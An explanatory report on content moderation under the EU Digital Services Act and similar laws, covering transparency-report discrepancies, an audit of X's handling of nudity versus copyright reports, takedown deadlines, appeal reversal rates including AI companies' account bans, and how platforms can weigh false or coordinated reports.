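*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the transparency reports of eight large platforms with the EU's Transparency Database. Platforms must submit a statement of reasons to the database each time they restrict content or an account, and these eight submitted 630 million for the half-year. In principle, the two sources should agree on how many actions followed a notice.

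| Platform | Actions after Article 16 notices, platform's report | Actions after Article 16 notices, EU database | Actions after trusted flaggers' notices, platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 | 84 |
| X | 388,095 | none | 922 |
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 | 1,116 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 | 120 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 | 476 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 | 407 |
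| Pinterest | 1,362 | 335 | 362 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 | none |

For Facebook and Instagram, the number of actions in the database is close to the number in their reports. Snapchat has nearly 600 times as many actions in the database as in its report, and LinkedIn has about 50 times as many. X's entries are missing partly because it submitted statements about illegal content without specifying what kind of notice had prompted them.

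In their own reports, the platforms attribute about 1.15 million actions to Article 16 notices and fewer than 3,500 to trusted flaggers. The legal priority given to trusted flaggers therefore affects only a tiny share of cases on these platforms. One trusted flagger, Point de Contact, had 28,800 items removed in 2025, so most of its notices presumably went to other services or were counted under another category.

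### Why the figures are hard to compare

The number of actions divided by the number of notices can differ from the share of notices that led to action, because one notice can list several posts and several notices can concern one post. If ten people report the same video and the platform removes it, the platform has taken one action on ten justified notices, and the calculation gives an action rate of 10%. If only one person had reported the video, the rate would have been 100%.

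Platforms also disagree about what counts as automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. Pinterest reported that a very high share of its actions were fully automated, but 99% of its database entries recorded detection by people and a partly automated decision. X marked almost all its entries as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because the entries also showed X acting on posts the day they appeared. They suspect that separate teams at X prepare its reports and its database entries, because its reports were among the best of the eight platforms and its entries were the worst.

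Error rates can also mislead. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall (the share of violations it caught) of only 0.15%. Both figures can be true if violations are rare. Suppose 1,080 of every 100,000 items break the rules. Software that catches two of them and leaves almost everything else alone will be right about 98.9% of the time, because most items break no rules. Facebook reported a rounded accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%, so its software missed nearly half of the violations.

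Reported response times depend on when a platform starts and stops counting. Snap, which owns Snapchat, measures from detection to final action. Its *Austria* page gives medians of one minute for sexual content and seven minutes for drugs, but these cover all its enforcement, and a post may have been online for days before anyone detected it. In its earlier report, X gave a median of zero hours for acknowledging orders from authorities to remove content, because it sends the acknowledgement automatically. Its median time for handling those orders ranged from 5.7 to 46.8 hours, depending on the country and the type of content, although most of these medians are based on only one or two orders.

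Platforms also submitted entries to the database late. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period and had a median delay of 30.9 days between a decision and its database entry. TikTok's median was 17.6 days. These delays don't affect the person who made the report, but anyone using the database to follow a crisis as it unfolds will see incomplete data.

Stieffatre's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* cites a Commission finding that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. In the harmonised reports for the following half-year, the eight platforms recorded nearly 700 actions taken on their own initiative under their terms for every action that followed an Article 16 notice.

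The 99% can include illegal content, because LinkedIn and Pinterest record content that breaks both the law and their rules as a breach of their rules. Snapchat was the only platform to mark the overlap systematically, and it said that 28.9% of its actions under its own terms also involved illegal content. The Commission's figure mostly reflects which justification platforms prefer. They wrote their own rules and can apply them everywhere, but to find content illegal, they must interpret a particular country's law.

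### The same kind of image under two rules

Li and colleagues tested whether the reason given in a report affects how a platform responds. In 2024 they used AI to generate nude images of five fictional women, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that the faces matched no real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts, with hashtags common on adult content. They then reported the 50 posts one by one, in the name of the woman shown.

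They reported 25 posts under X's policy on non-consensual nudity, with a message in which the woman said "This is a photo of me" and that she did not consent to its being posted. They reported the other 25 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that requires platforms to remove infringing copies promptly after a valid complaint. In those reports, the woman claimed to own the copyright.

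| | Copyright | Non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

The first copyright removal took about 13 hours and the last about 25. X removed all the reported images of one woman within minutes of each other, which suggests that its staff or software handled related reports as a batch. The accounts in the nudity group received no penalty or message, although X's policy called for permanently suspending anyone who originally posted such images.

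Posts in both groups averaged fewer than ten views in three weeks, so the low audience can't explain the difference. A queue that ranks posts by audience might have left all 50 near the bottom, but X still dealt with the copyright complaints within about a day. Meta left up the Instagram video because the person shown hadn't complained, but that reason can't explain why the nudity reports failed, because as far as X could tell, each came from the woman in the picture.

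Li and colleagues conclude that X responds to legal pressure more than to its own policy. That is the most likely explanation, but the two routes also differed in other ways. The copyright form required a street address, a signature and a legal declaration, and when the researchers submitted a short message in a trial, X asked for more information. X may also use different staff for each route. The experiment clearly shows that the choice of form decided the outcome, but it can't separate the effect of the threat of liability from the effects of these other differences.

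Copyright is also a poor remedy for most victims. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so the law helps with a leaked selfie but not with a picture an ex-partner took. X forwards the complaint, including the complainant's name and address, to the account that posted the image, so a victim whose stalker posted it would have to give him her address to get it removed.

### Deadlines in hours

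The United States has since passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088 (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, can make the request. Platforms must also remove identical copies, which X had not done in the trial by Li and colleagues.

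Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline for *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. All but Apple's App Store had some way to report such images, though often not an easy one. Bluesky, for instance, placed the option under "Adult content" and required an account. X now has a dedicated option and promises on its *US Take It Down Act* page to remove images within 48 hours, even for people without an account. Someone would have to repeat the 2024 audit to find out whether X keeps that promise.

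India's deadlines are much shorter. Under rules in force since 20 February 2026, platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content, down from 36. This deadline applies to orders from the government or a court, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, so an ordinary user's report doesn't trigger it. For non-consensual intimate images, platforms have two hours from a complaint, down from 24, according to Telecomlive's *Just two hours*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Slashes Social Media Takedown Window to Three Hours* reports that they have seven days to deal with other user grievances.

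| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU, terrorist content | Removal order from an authority | 1 hour |
| India, intimate images | Complaint | 2 hours |
| India, unlawful content | Government or court order | 3 hours |
| EU hate speech code | Notice from an expert "monitoring reporter" | 24 hours to review |
| US Take It Down Act | Valid request | 48 hours |
| Türkiye, personality and privacy rights | Request from the person affected | 48 hours to respond |
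| India, other grievances | Complaint | 7 days |
| EU, Article 16 of the DSA | Notice from anyone | No fixed limit |

The one-hour limit rarely applies on X. According to X's *TERREG Report 2025*, the company removed 12 posts and three accounts in 2025 after orders with that limit. The hate speech code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *First results published under revised Code of Conduct* describes its monitoring reporters as non-profit or public bodies with relevant expertise. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* describes the Turkish duty as one to respond, so a platform can presumably meet it by refusing.

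Deadlines like these force platforms to review some reports first. In the surge example, a new report had to wait two days if moderators worked in order of arrival. That would use up the entire time allowed by the Take It Down Act and exceed the Indian limit for intimate images by 46 hours. If a platform reviewed those reports first, the other reports would wait longer unless it hired more moderators.

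### What speed costs

For a platform under time pressure, removing reported content without examining it closely is cheaper than hiring more reviewers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the Take It Down Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". Platforms face large fines for leaving up an unlawful image, but the Act protects them from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith. She is particularly concerned about false complaints against trans people, sex workers who publish consensual images, and political speech.

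A rough calculation with partly invented figures shows how strong the incentive could be. If the FTC fined a platform for one in every hundred valid requests it ignored, ignoring a valid request would cost about $531 on average. If wrongly removing a lawful image cost $50 in complaints and lost goodwill, a platform that cared only about money would remove any image with more than about a 9% chance of being unlawful. Among images right at that threshold, it would take down roughly ten lawful ones for every unlawful one.

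The X audit offers some evidence that platforms check little in their fast channels. X accepted all 25 copyright complaints, although the researchers had invented the complainants and picked their addresses at random. It also suspended the accounts that had posted the images. Li and colleagues present these removals as a success, and they would be for a real victim, but X would probably also have accepted a well-written copyright complaint from someone with no right to make it.

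Haste can also lead a platform to leave harmful content up. TikTok's median time in digiQ's test was half an hour, well within India's three-hour limit, but most of the content that digiQ considered illegal stayed online. A platform can meet a deadline to make a decision even if it decides wrongly, while a deadline to remove content makes it more likely to err by removing too much.

Shorter limits also leave less time for careful review. X's process of second opinions, specialists and lawyers could hardly fit into three hours, and every median handling time in its earlier report on removal orders was longer than that. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* warns that India's limits could lead to opaque censorship and make it harder for smaller platforms to compete, since they are less able to staff reviewers around the clock.

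Li sees a case for legal deadlines, despite the risk of what she calls "collateral damage", because X ignored reports that were not backed by a law. She also told Hindi that the Take It Down Act still leaves victims to search for the images, document them, report them and start again when they reappear on another site. US copyright law lets people whose lawful images were removed by mistake send a counter-notice to have them restored. The Take It Down Act has no equivalent, so people whose images are wrongly removed under it must rely on the platform's own appeals process.

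## What appeals reveal about wrong decisions

In the EU, people can appeal a platform's decision to the platform and then to an independent body, whether their own post was removed or a post they reported stayed up. Platforms must publish how often they reverse their decisions. These figures are the most direct public evidence of moderation mistakes, but they cover only the decisions that people appealed.

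### Two levels of appeal

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to run an internal complaint system. Users can complain if a platform removes or hides their content, suspends or closes their account, stops them earning money from their posts, or rejects a notice they submitted. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, complaints are free and users have at least six months to make them. The platform must give reasons for its answer, and it can't leave the decision entirely to software.

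Some platforms offer less than this. *Rights without reach* (2025), a test of five platforms by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that YouTube had a complaint procedure for reported videos but none for reported comments. X accepted complaints about rejected notices, but not about rejected reports made under its own rules. HateAid considers both practices illegal.

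Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body without first complaining to the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) counts nine such bodies in eight countries. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user pays nothing or a small fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith.

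### How often platforms reverse themselves

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that had made them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed 30%, or almost 50 million.

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (Maynard) adds up the figures in the largest services' harmonised reports for the second half of 2025. Services that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39.1%.

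| Service | Complaints, July–December 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

The apparent rise in reversals from 30% to 39% may not be real, because Google Search, which received more complaints than any other service, didn't disclose how many succeeded. The overall rate could be anywhere from 28%, if it rejected them all, to 56%, if it accepted them all. All these figures also come from the platforms themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues found that the same set of reports often didn't match the EU's database on how much content the platforms had restricted.

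The differences between services are also hard to interpret. A marketplace may remove a shop's product listing because a document is missing, then restore it when the shop supplies the document. The marketplace will record this as a reversal even if its original decision was reasonable. YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, that it rarely admits them or that it receives many hopeless complaints. Some evidence supports the last explanation. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same half-year, more than one for every five complaints it decided.

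The reversal rate can also depend on whether duplicate appeals are counted. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 3,255 approved appeals, 2,960 rejected ones and 1,441 duplicates for the first half of 2025, and gives the approved share as 43%. Without the duplicates, which needed no decision of their own, the rate is 52%.

### What independent reviewers find

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute settlement body based in Ireland, asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. If the post is still online, the Centre can use the link the user supplied instead. According to its *Transparency Report*, the Centre made 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, and 7,378 of them were default decisions.

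| What the user contested | Decisions after a real review | Platform overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post left up | Just over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| A post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| An account suspension | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Default decisions show that a platform did not cooperate, but not whether its original decision was right. If the Centre counted them with its real reviews, its overturn rate would be 88% instead of 59%. Maynard's total for all dispute settlement bodies in the second half of 2025, 85.5% against the platforms, does not separate the two kinds and is probably inflated in the same way. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work at the German body User Rights, report that it decided against platforms in 84.4% of cases overall and 72.1% of those where it could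 examine the substance.

People trying to recover an account fare worst. Meta sent the Centre content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension, or sent only the text of the user's profile. The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reported that YouTube had earlier withheld content, saying the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement.

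The 59% also depends on who brings cases. Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech, including digiQ, submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes over posts left up that the Centre reviewed. The Centre sided with them in 68% of these disputes. Without their cases, the rate for posts left up would fall from 63% to a little under 60%. The results also differ by subject. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech but 31% of those reported as misinformation.

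Platforms often change nothing after a user wins a dispute. The Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms carried out its decisions for the three groups. At User Rights, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of disputes with TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of those with Meta's platforms. Some of these successes came before any ruling, because User Rights first shows the platform the user's explanation and lets it reverse its decision.

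### Appeals against refusals to remove

HateAid tested how platforms handle complaints from people who want something removed. Between April 2024 and July 2025, it reported 301 posts and comments to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, after lawyers had judged each one very likely illegal. The platforms removed 44% after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. HateAid then filed 134 internal complaints about decisions to leave content up. The share that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

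| Platform | Complaints that succeeded, 2024 | Complaints that succeeded, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 37.5% | 6% |
| Instagram | 33% | 0% |
| TikTok | 19% | 0% |
| X | 18% | 21% |

Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's platforms began deciding HateAid's complaints much faster and accepting fewer of them. In 2024, Facebook took more than a week to decide half of the complaints. In 2025, it decided 94% within three days, nearly always against HateAid. Meta had relaxed its rules on hateful content in January 2025, which might explain the change, although a company's own rules can't make illegal content legal.

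TikTok decided 76% of the complaints in 2024 after exactly 30 minutes. HateAid suspects that software made these decisions, which Article 20 would forbid. The timing is suspicious, but TikTok might produce a similar pattern by sending out staff decisions in batches.

HateAid also took 50 cases to dispute settlement bodies. Half had no decision after 90 days. In the other half, the bodies found 20 items illegal, and platforms removed 13 of them. Four more disappeared during the proceedings. The bodies' performance varied greatly. User Rights got 73% of the content in its cases removed, while ADROIT in Malta decided none of its 11 cases and RTR in Austria decided one of 14.

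After all these steps, 57% of the content was gone. HateAid does not present its results as representative, and the yearly figures for each platform are based on few complaints. Its lawyers may also have judged some items more strictly than a court would. Still, the test has an advantage over the platforms' statistics, because someone outside the platform had assessed every item before the first report.

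### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A low reversal rate can come from good decisions or from reviewers who repeat the original mistake, so it does not measure how often decisions are wrong. Instagram's reversal rate for HateAid's reports was 0% in 2025, but in the lawyers' view, Instagram was wrong each time it refused to remove something.

A high reversal rate is no easier to interpret, because few people appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 1% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those. It has acknowledged 3,000 mistakes, or 0.3% of its removals. Users didn't appeal 990,000 of the removals, and the appeals don't show how many of those were wrong.

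| Share of unappealed removals that were wrong | Total wrong removals | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 52,500 | 5.3% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 30% |

If *a* is the share of decisions that users appeal, *r* the share of appealed decisions that were wrong and *u* the share of unappealed decisions that were wrong, then

error rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

When *a* is 1%, the overall error rate depends almost entirely on *u*, which the platform hasn't measured. That rate may be lower than *r*, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. It may also be higher. Some people with a good case never learn that they can appeal, expect to lose, or no longer care about the post by the time it comes down, while a spammer with thousands of accounts may appeal every removal automatically.

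A platform can also change its reversal rate without changing the quality of its moderation. In the example, 3,000 appeals succeeded and 7,000 failed. Suppose the platform introduces a longer appeal form that deters 5,000 of the people who would have lost and 1,000 of those who would have won. The reversal rate rises from 30% to 50%, while the number of corrected mistakes falls from 3,000 to 2,000.

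Appeal figures also leave out some wrong decisions to keep posts up, because someone can appeal such a decision only after reporting the post and getting an answer. YouTube didn't tell HateAid what it had decided on 48% of reports in 2024 and 34% in 2025. Harmful posts that nobody reported don't appear in the appeal figures either.

### Checking decisions nobody appealed

A platform can estimate the error rate among its unappealed decisions by having experienced reviewers decide a random sample of them again. Suppose they re-examine 1,000 of the 990,000 unappealed removals and find 50 mistakes. The best estimate of the error rate is then 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. That means there were probably between 36,000 and 63,000 mistakes among the unappealed removals, compared with the 3,000 found through the 10,000 appeals.

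The reviewers should not see the original decision, because knowing it may make them more likely to agree with it. Two people can judge each post independently, with a third to settle disagreements. If experienced reviewers disagree on 10% of posts, some of the apparent mistakes are close calls.

Posts that the platform left up need a different sampling method, because most of them are harmless. If one in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one violation. The platform can instead sample more posts from groups where violations are more likely, such as those a classifier scored as borderline, and weight the results by the size of each group. It still needs some posts from the low-scoring group, or it will miss the kinds of harm that its classifier can't recognise.

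OpenAI described similar checks in its DSA report for 2024. Human raters periodically review what its classifiers flag, and internal experts review its moderators' work. That description doesn't include how often either group found mistakes, so outsiders can't use the checks to judge OpenAI's appeal figures.

### Using reversals to correct classifiers

When a platform reverses an automated removal, it gains an example of a harmless post that the classifier mistook for a harmful one. When it reverses a decision to leave a post up, it gains an example of the opposite mistake. Engineers can add both to the data they use to retrain the classifier, or they can change the score at which the classifier acts.

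Suppose a classifier gives each post a score from 0 to 1, and the platform automatically removes anything above 0.80. On appeal, reviewers reverse 60% of removals with scores between 0.80 and 0.85, but only 5% of those above 0.95. The platform could raise the threshold to 0.85, which would leave up some harmful posts along with the harmless ones. Or it could send posts between 0.80 and 0.85 to moderators and keep removing higher-scoring posts automatically, though this would lengthen their queue.

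Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use outside rulings in this way, particularly those that give reasons. In one Appeals Centre Europe case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the photo after the ruling. If a classifier had made the mistake, engineers could learn from the explanation that it had missed the blurring. A default decision gives engineers nothing to learn from, and a platform that treated all 7,378 of them as proven mistakes would be training its classifier on posts the Centre never examined.

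Reversals also over-represent the people who appeal most. Suppose photographers appeal 20% of wrongful removals and teenagers appeal 2%. If each group wins 100 appeals, the photographers' reversals represent 500 wrongful removals and the teenagers' represent 5,000. A classifier trained on the 200 reversals would treat the two problems as equally common. Engineers could correct this by weighting each teenager's reversal ten times as heavily, but they would need to re-review a random sample of removals to learn how often each group appeals wrongful ones.

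### Bans and appeals at AI companies

AI companies mostly act against accounts, because a private chat has no public post to remove. Anthropic publishes worldwide figures every six months, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
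| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources* on the campaign site No AI Lockout, which attributes them to Anthropic. The table omits the first half of 2025, when Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

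Between late 2025 and early 2026, the number of bans rose nearly eightfold. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, but their success rate tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The true reversal rate could be higher than 10.6%, because Anthropic reports how many appeals it received, not how many it decided. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* warns users that replies are taking longer than usual.

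Users did not appeal about 96.5% of the bans in early 2026. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The actual number is probably much lower, since someone who opens accounts in bulk for fraud has little reason to appeal, but the published figures don't rule out 1.2 million. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to harmful use, such as signing up from an unsupported country, and doesn't break down the total by reason.

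OpenAI publishes less in an accessible form. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives numbers for government requests and child safety reports, but none for bans or appeals. Its data on complaints in the EU is in spreadsheets that accompany the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

Wrongful bans can come in batches. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI mistakenly suspended some users and restored their access within three hours, according to a copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). But not everyone got back in, and in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had received a ban email that day said that his appeal had been rejected in an automated message. OpenAI's support staff advised him to appeal again. A reviewer who looks at one account at a time may not notice that a ban came from a fault affecting many.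 And when a company restores many accounts at once, its appeal figures may not include those mistakes.

Public attention may also help an appeal succeed. In October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of the security researcher @log4j for "cyber abuse", two days after he published his analysis of the software in his own Samsung television. Other programmers protested, and an OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had never banned such work and that the boundary was hard to draw. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It is impossible to tell whether the appeal would have succeeded without the protest.

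### What a chatbot user can contest

Banned users of Claude can log in and fill out an appeal form. Users can also challenge a warning by email, or request a review if Anthropic has paused their organisation's access. OpenAI accepts appeals against account closures through a link in its notification email or a web form, and said in its report for 2024 that a person reviews them.

Losing an account can also mean losing the work stored in it. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, with restrictions that depend on the violation. The user in the OpenAI thread had years of work in his account and asked to at least retrieve it. Other OpenAI customers, some paying $200 a month, said in November 2026 that they had lost access to their saved chats when the company closed their accounts, according to unverified reports in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and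 Pro Accounts* (2026).

The DSA offers chatbot users less protection than social media users. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the law's scope, and OpenAI says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions". The clearest cases involve something a user has published, such as a shared conversation or a custom version of ChatGPT in OpenAI's store. If OpenAI blocks one of these, it restricts a user's content much as a social media platform does.

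Article 20 does not cover a model's refusal to answer, because it applies to decisions about accounts and about information that users provide, and a refusal does not remove anything the user posted. This would still be true if the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which it was assessing in April 2026, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports that ChatGPT's search feature has since reached about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, more than four times the threshold for designation.

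Users can rephrase a refused request or press the thumbs-down button, but neither leads to a second decision with reasons. Wrongful refusals therefore don't show up in the appeal figures, however common they are.

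## False and coordinated reports, and how platforms weigh reporters

Some wrong decisions start with unreliable reports, because users misread posts, flag opinions they dislike and sometimes organise to silence someone. A platform that acted on every report would remove a lot of harmless content, but it would miss much of the harm its users notice if it ignored every doubtful report. It can do better by weighting each report according to who sent it and who else reported the same post.

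### Mistakes, dislike and brigading

A mistaken reporter sincerely believes that a harmless post breaks a rule. This happens easily, since few of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had checked the rules before flagging. People make different mistakes, so these reports are usually spread across many posts.

Other users report posts to express disapproval. Research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) found that contributors to Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with. Such reports can pile up on a post that annoys a large group, even if nobody coordinates them.

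In a brigading campaign, the organisers choose a target and then look for a rule to report it under. This is still brigading even if some participants sincerely think the target deserves removal. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) uses the word more narrowly, to mean mass commenting, posting or similar behaviour meant to harass or silence people. It uses a separate term, "mass reporting", for groups that work together to get content or accounts wrongly removed.

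### The networks Meta removed

Meta has described several mass-reporting networks, most of them political. In July 2021 it removed E47, a Vietnamese Facebook group that mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. That December it announced the removal of a separate Vietnamese network, which had targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its operators filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. Many also kept fake accounts that impersonated the targets so they could report the real accounts as fake.

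In early 2022, Meta removed a Russian network that had repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations (Meta, 2022). In the second quarter, it removed about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages in Indonesia that had falsely reported people for hate speech, impersonation, terrorism and bullying, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. A platform that reviews the most dangerous content first would probably put a false report of terrorism near the front of its queue.

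These cases show that people put serious effort into false reporting, but not how well it works. Gleicher gives the number of complaints in the Vietnamese case without saying how many posts or accounts Facebook wrongly removed. The cases also don't show how common such networks are. Meta's *Security* page lists more than 200 takedowns since 2017, but that total includes covert influence operations and cyber espionage.

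Finding fake accounts would stop only some of these campaigns, because the Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic accounts and duplicates of them. Fake accounts are also plentiful. Meta (2026) found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to hold as stock until they looked old enough to trust. A buyer could use such accounts for false reports as easily as for spam.

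A false copyright claim may succeed with only one sender. X accepted all 25 copyright complaints in the experiment by Li and colleagues, although the complainants did not exist. Google processes some legal notices automatically, and most notices it receives are copyright requests, largely from senders with a record of valid claims. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 states that no appeal changed a fully automated removal from web search that affected EU users. Appeals reveal only some mistakes, so this doesn't prove the removals were right. A track record also offers limited protection against someone who first files valid claims to earn trust.

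### Suspensions under Article 23

Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, and then to stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period, according to the text in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*. Platforms must judge each case separately, using factors that include how many unfounded submissions the person made, what share of their total these were, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

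When Google suspends someone for submitting unfounded notices, the suspension lasts up to six months. During that time, Google closes the person's requests with an automatic reply and without assessing them, even if they are justified. People can contest a suspension by mailing a letter to Google's legal department.

Platforms rarely use this power against people who send notices. Google suspended 67 users for unfounded notices in the first half of 2025. In the second half, the largest platforms together reported 438 suspensions for unfounded notices and 1,654,304 for unfounded complaints, according to Maynard's totals.

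YouTube imposed more than nine in ten of the suspensions for complaints, but it may have suspended far fewer than 1.5 million people. In the previous half-year, Google stated that YouTube did not restrict users' ability to complain. Google instead listed 114,362 appeals about YouTube advertisements that it had suspended or not processed. If YouTube's later figure also counts appeals about advertisements, it is weak evidence that ordinary users send hopeless complaints.

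The 438 suspensions don't show that false notices are rare. Article 23 covers legal notices, while the campaigns Meta described used Facebook's ordinary reporting tools. It also targets only frequent misuse, so it wouldn't apply to 500 people who each send one false notice about the same journalist. KPMG lists Article 23 among the content moderation duties for which auditors gave platforms the most negative opinions.

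### Why a fixed number of reports is a bad trigger

If a platform simply hid every post that received a fixed number of reports, say ten, whether a post was hidden would depend mostly on how many people had seen it. A harmless post with a million viewers would be hidden if one in 50,000 reported it, because that makes 20 reports. A threat seen by 100 people would stay up even if five of them reported it.

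If ten reports were enough to hide a post, an attacker with ten accounts could hide any post on the platform. An attacker who didn't know the limit could find it by adding reports until a post vanished. The 575,000 accounts from Pakistan could hide 57,500 posts even if each account filed only one report.

Raising the limit from 10 reports to 100 would force attackers to file ten times as many, but it would also keep harmful posts with small audiences online. A limit based on reports per view would stop penalizing posts for being popular, but it would make people with few followers easier to target, because ten attackers are a large share of an audience of 200. No single number works well, because ten reports from strangers who read a post carefully are much stronger evidence than ten from one person with ten accounts.

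### Weighing reports by the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, can take this difference into account. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a post is bad divided by the chance that it is good:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds that a post of this kind is bad, before anyone reports it. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the reporter is to flag a bad post than a good one.

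Suppose 1% of posts are bad, which makes the prior odds 1 to 99. If a reporter flags 60% of the bad posts they see and 5% of the good ones, each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12.

| Independent reports | Odds that the post is bad | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 12 to 99 | 11% |
| 2 | 144 to 99 | 59% |
| 3 | 1,728 to 99 | 95% |

After one report from a fairly good reporter, there is still an 89% chance that the post is harmless, because harmless posts are much more common than harmful ones. Two reports justify a quick look by a moderator, but if the platform automatically removed every post with two reports, about four in ten removals would be wrong.

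The multiplication is valid only if the reporters judged the post independently. If one person sent both reports from two accounts, or the second reporter copied the first, the second report adds no information, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 11%.

The table leaves out the evidence from viewers who don't report a post. Suppose only one viewer in 100 pays enough attention to consider reporting. Then 0.6% of viewers will report a bad post and 0.05% will report a good one, so each report still has a ratio of 12. Among 1,000 viewers, we would expect six reports of a bad post and at most one of a good post. If only two of the 1,000 report it, the probability that it is bad is about 0.6%, which is lower than before anyone saw it. If two of 100 viewers report it, the probability is about 46%. The formula therefore accounts for how many people saw the post, which a fixed limit on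 the number of reports does not.

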